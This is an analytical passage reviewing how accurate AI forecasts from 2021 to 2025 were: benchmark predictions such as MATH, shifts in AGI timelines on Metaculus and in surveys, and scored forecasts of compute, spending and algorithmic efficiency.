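Benchmark forecasts made between 2021 and 2025 largely underestimated steady growth in capability, particularly those by superforecasters. This is not true of AI forecasts in general, and people who followed the field closely had much smaller errors by 2025. The errors also had different causes. On MATH in 2022, forecasters missed a sudden jump, while in 2025 Todd trusted the long-run trend too much after the pace had changed. Paying more attention to the long-run average would have made the forecasts worse in both cases. It would have been better to extend the recent trend on a logarithmic scale and leave more room for a jump.

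The record of AI forecasts doesn't establish that forecasters overreact to model releases. Forecast dates for AGI have moved a lot and changed direction several times, but the biggest move, on Metaculus in 2022–23, has hardly reversed. Shifts in survey results reflect both real changes of opinion and changes in who answered, and small differences in question wording can affect the answers more than a year of news. The laboratory evidence that people overreact to weak signals is a better reason for caution than anything in these forecasts.

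The few scored forecasts of spending and chips mostly suggest that forecasters do not neglect these structural inputs. Cotra and Kokotajlo both did well on quantities that people could measure and extrapolate. The serious mistake was about algorithmic efficiency, which also changes slowly but is much harder to observe. Nobody can yet say whether forecasters neglect lead times, because the delays that would expose the error are still a few years away.
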